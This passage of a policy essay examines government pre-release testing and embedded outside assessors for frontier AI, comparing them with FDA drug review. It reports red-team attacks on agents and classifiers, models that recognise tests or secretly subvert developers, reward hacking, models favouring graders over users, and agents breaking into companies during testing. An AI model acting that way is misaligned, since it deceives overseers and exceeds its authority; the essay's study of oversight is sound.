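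In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the result. They found errors in the data and argued that the 2012 study had left out obvious explanations. When they corrected the data and added more variables, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) makes the idea of rushing more plausible. It found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at these times have more harmful effects, including deaths. Nobody had imposed these deadlines in exchange for fees, so if rushing explains the harm, regulators make worse decisions when they hurry, regardless of who funds them.

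### Whether close contact makes regulators lenient

Another danger, besides haste, is leniency. Early advice could encourage "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Officials who helped design a trial may be reluctant to admit later that it was a bad one. The fees alone give the FDA more reason to be quick than to be lenient, because it collects them whether or not it approves a drug and can meet a deadline by rejecting one. But the companies also help negotiate the terms each time the fee program is renewed.

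Secrecy adds to the suspicion. Prescrire International's *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), an editorial in an independent drug bulletin, argues that a public agency should set standards for trials through detailed public guidelines rather than through confidential advice to individual companies. This is a good argument for publishing advice once it no longer reveals trade secrets, but a less convincing one against giving any, because guidelines can't anticipate every new kind of drug.

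Critics often cite aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ramachandran (2022) told Congress that the FDA had approved it based on an unvalidated proxy for patients' health, despite safety concerns from its independent advisers. The case shows that the FDA can overrule outside experts in a company's favour, but one approval can't show how often contact with a company leads to leniency.

The broader evidence gives little sign of leniency. Companies that European regulators had advised did not win approval much more often than companies without advice, which they should have if the regulators had been lenient with them. Regulators also rejected two-thirds of the trial designs companies brought them, and 14 of the 88 companies that followed the advice still failed. The American breakthrough drugs had no more side effects per patient. None of these findings rules out leniency about how well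 a drug works, which is harder to detect than a safety problem.

### What carries over to AI

An AI company could use much of this procedure. Before training a model, it could send a regulator a short list of questions, such as which tests would show that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon, along with its own proposed answers. The regulator could reply in writing by a fixed date, and the company could explain any departure from the advice before release. Regulators would do well to let reviewers extend a deadline when a serious safety question is still open, and to avoid budgets that depend on how quickly reviews are finished.

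An AI regulator's answers would be less useful than the FDA's, because drug trials have agreed endpoints, the outcomes that decide whether a drug has worked. A cancer trial, for example, can count how many patients are alive after five years. Nobody has an equivalent measure of whether an AI model is safe, and common safety benchmarks can rank the same models in different orders. The regulator could still warn a company that a test was worthless, but promising that passing a particular test would be enough would be much harder.

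A drug company also has a strong reason to follow the regulator's advice, because the regulator can refuse approval. Even so, 29 of the 79 companies with unacceptable trial designs did not change them to fit the advice. AI developers generally don't need comparable approval to release a model. Governments now test some models before release, but a company that ignores their advice may lose nothing.

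AI development also moves faster than drug development. A wait of 70 days matters little before a trial that lasts three years, but an AI company may release several models in a year and change each one after release. An AI regulator would have to answer faster or give advice that applies to a whole series of models. It should also record each company's plan before giving advice, as the EMA did, so that researchers can later check whether the company changed the plan.

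## Government testing of AI models before release

Governments have mostly tested unreleased AI models when developers have invited them to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also runs the Alignment Project, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) try to find out what dangerous things a new model can do and whether its safeguards work. Unlike a drug regulator, neither can refuse approval.

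### How the institutes got access

The British and American governments announced their institutes around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. OpenAI made a deal with the British institute in June 2024 and then offered the American one early access, according to *OpenAI open to federal safety testing*. In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to new models before and after their release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to its parent agency, NIST. The American institute was then called the US AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025 (later note in BABL AI, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and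 OpenAI*, 2024).

By 2025 the testers were getting much more than a finished product. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could study the others separately. Anthropic supplied models with different levels of protection, along with documents on how its safeguards worked and their known weaknesses.

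AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent (which can operate a computer for its user) in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic had daily contact with the institutes at critical times. Neither company has disclosed how many days the testers had with a finished model before its release, the most important figure for judging whether they had enough time.

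The testers reported weaknesses to the companies, which decided what to do about them. The institutes also left it to the companies to tell the public what the tests had found.

### What the tests found and changed

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025, and these are the best records of what government testing has changed.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

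This is an impressive result, but it isn't really an example of testing before release. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, but CAISI then attacked the version that customers were already using. The quick repair also suggests that fixing the flaws late took little effort, as it did for most of the software defects that Menzies and colleagues studied. But finding them late left customers exposed in the meantime.

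AISI's work on biological misuse is a better example. AISI looked for weaknesses in a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. Over the summer AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, enforce its policies differently, and retrain the classifiers, the smaller models that detect dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Defeating all of them at once then took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been caught.

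Both institutes also tested the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness that the testers found, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some of them individually. In one case it redesigned its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness, the largest design change either company reported.

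| | CAISI with OpenAI | AISI with OpenAI | Both institutes with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse | Classifiers that block harmful requests |
| Weaknesses reported | 2 | More than a dozen reports | "A range", with no total |
| Time to fix | One business day | Not given | Not given |
| Largest change | Repair of both flaws | Changes to product, enforcement and classifiers | Redesign of the safeguards |
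| Release delayed or cancelled | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The companies wrote these accounts, and they had an obvious reason to choose cases where the weakness was fixed. A company would be much less keen to publicise a serious weakness that it had decided not to fix. The institutes' own statements add little. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains the purpose of the work, praises the access, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and also refers readers to the companies' posts.

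The institutes' endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies invented anything. But neither statement includes a count of weaknesses, a measure of how serious they were, or a list of those not yet fixed. The institutes also needed the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model, so they had a reason to be polite.

It is also unclear how much the government testers added to what other people would have found. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and AISI was only one of several outside groups that took part. AISI's special access let it find some weaknesses that a real attacker would have had great trouble finding. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent are stronger evidence that outsiders notice things developers miss, because OpenAI's own checks had missed them and they had reached customers.

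Almost all the changes were to safeguards around the models, such as filters and monitoring. A company can replace these without training the main model again, so a late test can still be useful. Neither company reported changing how it trained the model itself because of a government tester's findings.

### The June 2026 order

The American government became much more involved in 2026. In March the White House was still telling Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the administration changed its mind.

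Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order also ruled out its use as the basis for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this clause and describes what happened next.

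On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users. A bipartisan group in the House asked the department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Lawfare reported that the models returned on 1 July.

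OpenAI was next. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the White House's request it limited access to a small group of companies and organisations that the White House had approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. When OpenAI agreed to the limits, it said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) noted. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

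These were the first prominent cases in which government concern about a model clearly changed who could use it and when. The public can't tell whether the changes made anyone safer, because the administration has not published the standards it used. It reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and kept it secret. In early November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

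### Whether the scheme is still voluntary

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the administration has created a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted this when Trump signed the order, and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

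An article in Just Security argues the opposite. The order uses the word "voluntary" in both of its main provisions and creates no licensing requirement. The article argues that the order could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would soon stop officials who tried to impose a permit system without that authority.

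This is a good account of the order, but the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without it, using export controls it already had the power to impose. OpenAI received its "request" two weeks later and had good reason to think that refusing might bring the same treatment. The courts also offer little protection in a dispute that lasts 19 days, because a company may get its model back sooner by cooperating than by suing.

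In practice, the government decided when two companies could release their models, which is the main job of a licensing authority. But under an ordinary licensing system, applicants also know what standard they have to meet and how to appeal. A former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS called the arrangement "almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for not hiring experts in advance. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes the government repeatedly intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

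Five Democratic senators complained about this in August, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, they accepted that the government must be able to act quickly against real dangers, but asked for a public framework set in law. This would probably suit the companies too, because even a strict rule is easier to plan for than a phone call two weeks before a launch.

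### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

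| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
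| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The original version has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations, which, according to BillTrack50's summary, would check whether the safety framework each developer had written adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model in an emergency, even one that a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

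The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the administration already does. Schiff introduced it as part of a larger package on AI safety, according to Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. CAISI could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is presumably one of those inputs, so CAISI might be able to impose something like the AI Futures Project's cap on capability research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise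 civil penalties.

The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Some of the AI Futures Project's staff expect AI to have taken over programming at the leading companies by then. The original FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its three main sets of rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

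One reason for the wait is that a regulator can't enforce a limit on something it can't measure. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no accepted way to measure whether humans might lose control of a model, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. But CAISI doesn't need a finished standard to examine a model. Congress could require access now and set the passing threshold later, relying on the emergency power in the meantime.

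#### What the companies have proposed

Khan was writing about a plan that OpenAI published in June. It would make CAISI's tests compulsory before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish its tests on time. If five companies each released six models a year and a proper test took one team a month, CAISI would need two or three teams working all year, and more whenever several companies launched at once.

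OpenAI also says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. That role sounds much stronger than running tests that cannot block anything.

Anthropic's proposal, which came eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Companies' public principles are therefore a poor guide to the specific legislation they will support.

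### How early is 30 days?

Thirty days before releasing a model, a company has usually finished the most expensive part of training. It can still add filters, limit who gets the model, train it a little more or postpone the launch, but it can't cheaply change the data or methods it started with.

The timing of testing hardly matters when the problem is a weak filter, but it matters more when the problem is something the model has learned to do. Suppose a company trains a model for four months, and in the second month the model starts faking results on programming tasks that are too hard for it. An evaluator who tests saved versions during training might notice this at once. The company could then fix the tasks that reward faking and resume from an earlier saved version, losing a few weeks. If the evaluator first sees the model a month before launch, the company has to choose between a superficial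 fix and repeating months of work while customers wait.

That example holds only if the evaluator would spot the problem early and a late correction wouldn't work. Both assumptions are plausible, but no government has published a case that tests them.

A better argument for earlier access is that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a security test, and no check scheduled for the month before launch would have prevented that. In a coalition letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally. Because companies use powerful models for their own work first, this argument holds even if late fixes are not expensive.

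The companies' accounts offer some support for longer access. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with an institute can be more valuable than a single test before release, and Anthropic found that ongoing work uncovered more complex weaknesses. This favours keeping the same testers from one model to the next. It is weaker evidence for giving them access during training, since the work was mostly on safeguards.

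Testing during training can't replace the final test, because an unfinished model is not the one people will use. A worrying behavior may disappear by the end of training, and a model that seems harmless in the second month may have learned to write dangerous software by the fourth. A government that wanted to test both during and after training would need more testers, and Khan already doubts that CAISI has enough.

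### Secrecy, delay and political misuse

Companies have good reasons to be more protective of training than of finished models. A customer can use a model without learning how the company made it, but an evaluator who follows the training may see the methods that rivals would most like to copy. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of a leak or theft. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the company's computers and taking no code away.

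A government regulator can publish its standards, including what it tests for and what counts as failure, without revealing trade secrets, though it might have to withhold the details of some tests on weapons. After a release, it could also publish how many serious weaknesses it found and how many the company had fixed. The 2025 accounts would be much more informative if the institutes had done this.

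RANE warned in June that limits on releases would slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The longer of the two delays so far lasted under three weeks, while the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. But repeated delays would add up, and a company that can't predict them may lose customers even if it eventually gets permission to release its model. Giving testers earlier access could shorten the wait, because they would have less to learn about the model at the end. A fixed deadline would also help companies plan, but it could make testers rush, as the FDA's deadlines may have done.

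Political misuse is harder to guard against. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a new model before an election, or approving one company's model while delaying a rival's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials who can keep a company from earning revenue will use that power to extract concessions. They might first ask to see how a model handles dangerous requests, then move on to what it says about politics.

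These cases are hypothetical, but the suspicion has some basis. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Because the evidence is secret, neither Anthropic's supporters nor the administration's can prove their case to outsiders.

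Government access during training would increase this danger. An official who can object to a model's training data could influence what the model tells millions of people without giving an order that outsiders would see. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule it. Those safeguards would work for a decision to block a release, which is hard to hide, but would be less effective against a private suggestion to a training team.

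Separating the people who test models from the people who can block a release would help. Evaluators could report their findings to the company and the regulator, with no authority to ask for changes to the model's opinions. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favours a legal requirement to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Some companies have already let private evaluators in on terms the companies set, and six have agreed to outside auditors under the White House accord.

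## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Government testers usually see a model shortly before its release, when most of its training is over. An embedded assessor works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and can study a model while staff are still training it or have just begun to use it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for placing outside assessors inside AI companies. A model can do serious harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, and could also tamper with its successor. The risk also depends on things outside testers can't see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Some models can recognise a test, so they may behave better during it than they normally would.

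The heads of leading AI companies accepted the idea in September 2026. Anthropic pledged to let in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed this but warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators didn't get enough access or money, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

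*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would cover how a company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's first attempt at such an assessment is much more modest.

### OpenAI's four assessors

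OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models).

Apollo has the broadest task. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will test:

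1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a company can be confident that nothing happened only if it would have noticed. For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo model versions saved at different points in training, some of the training data, and records from its monitoring systems, and will let it talk with researchers.

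METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It wants to find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can question saved versions of the model and read transcripts of its work, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

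*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model cheats to earn its reward. Reviewing the tests is useful because a model's good score means little if the test can't detect the behaviour.

Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It plans to publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this closely resembles contract work. The project is also the closest of the four to early involvement, because OpenAI can act on the findings while a model is still in training. Goodfire's close involvement in training makes its work useful to OpenAI but less useful as an independent check on the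 company.

The pilot is too new to have produced public findings, and Transluce wasn't due to start until early December. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI gives some idea of what access to training can reveal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a joint study in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what their grader preferred over what users had asked for. An assessor who tested only the finished model might have noticed this preference but couldn't have seen it grow during training.

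### What the assessors can see and publish

OpenAI's protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure place to do it, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce has published the fullest account of how these terms work in practice.

Transluce's staff can use a few models, at least one of which OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so a refusal would at least hurt the company's reputation.

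The assessors work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides, which reduces the risk of leaks. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole pilot in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff are likely to discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report.

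**Conversations with staff.** In Von Arx's reading, only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask it to approve more people.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined and no records showed the gap, Apollo could report the refusal and say that it limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report the gap. The rule protects OpenAI from false claims based on gossip or faulty memory, but it also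 lets the company control whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

**Conflicts of interest.** The protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which in other industries usually restrict how soon someone can move between an auditor and its client. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is unavoidable for people who will handle trade secrets. The screening would be more reassuring if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI rejected and why, as it will for requests for access.

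If Transluce objects to a refusal or redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee is more independent than the executives, but it belongs to a foundation whose wealth is almost entirely a stake in OpenAI.

Transluce and Apollo write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers often allow this because announcing a flaw before it is fixed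 helps attackers, but they usually set a deadline so that a company can't delay bad news indefinitely.

The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's first argument for embedded assessment was that models can be dangerous inside a company before release, and those are the models the public will learn least about. The Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report, so a serious finding would reach somebody with authority over the company, but that protects the public only if the committee acts on it.

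OpenAI says in its defence that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody had forced it to choose any, but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. It is reasonable to call the first phase a trial, but Altman promised employee-level access, and the assessors say they don't have it.

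### METR's review of Anthropic

The most substantial assessment of this kind so far took place at Anthropic, where METR studied how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

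The access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves, and had not asked to.

#### How much faster?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

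Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. The answer depended heavily on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
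| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, so the true uncertainty is greater. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look steeper. But the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

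METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. One researcher at Anthropic, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

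In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a far larger speedup than the company's. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could be consistent with the company's speed only doubling. Suppose a project takes ten days, half spent on programming and half on waiting for a training run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, those five days shrink to less than half a day, but the project still takes almost five and a half days, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

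#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

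Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a report on how AI speeds up AI research would contain advice on how to do it, and rivals would read it closely. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

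METR's independence can't solve this problem. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest and competent reader might have reached a different conclusion. A second group of assessors with the same access could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

#### The earlier company report

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would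 have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the figure was noticeably below 2. Only someone who had seen the private report could have pointed this out, so it is one of the clearest benefits of METR's access.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

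On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

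#### Did METR change anything?

METR's criticism may not have prompted the statement, despite the timing, because Anthropic had several other reasons to make it. Anthropic had already said in a private report that an acceleration of more than 2 was plausible. In September, Dario Amodei had publicly named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. And a company preparing to sell shares can be sued if it leaves a known risk out of its filings. The basis Anthropic gave also differed from METR's criticism, which was about models that already existed in July.

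METR may still have affected the decision or its timing. Anthropic knew that an outsider had read its private report and might criticise the public one, which would make a vague statement harder to defend. Settling this would require a dated record of what Anthropic planned to say before METR arrived.

An earlier review comes closer to providing such a record. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and found that its evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that risk from automated research was very low. The main evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review along with an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. This is better evidence of influence, because the criticism was specific and the expected changes followed it, though only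 of influence on a report's wording. METR agreed with the report's conclusion for other reasons, and neither review shows that Anthropic trained, delayed or restricted a model differently.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, about a month after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

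The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how, not whether, to communicate with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can assign someone to work with an evaluator and still forbid them to pass on certain information. Whether the researchers passed on such information, and whether dismissal was a fair response, depends on what they sent and how they understood the rules. Outsiders would need the messages and the investigation's findings to judge that. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article from people who help AI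 whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a sign of what goes wrong when companies police themselves. That concern about self-policing is fair, but it doesn't settle who was right in this case.

An employee who hears that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator has a good reason to say less to the next evaluator, whoever was right in the dispute. This effect would be hard to measure because assessors wouldn't know what employees had chosen not to tell them.

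OpenAI's list of approved employees could help, because people on it have clear permission to talk. It does not help someone outside the list who has noticed a problem, who may be the person the assessors most need to meet. OpenAI could reduce the fear of talking to assessors by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering their questions in good faith. It could also tell the Safety and Security Committee whenever it dismisses someone who has spoken to an assessor, so that people who did not make the decision could review it.

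### The White House accord

Six companies have made a broader but vaguer commitment to outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, which set no dates. They agreed on deadlines in December after meeting the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

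| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

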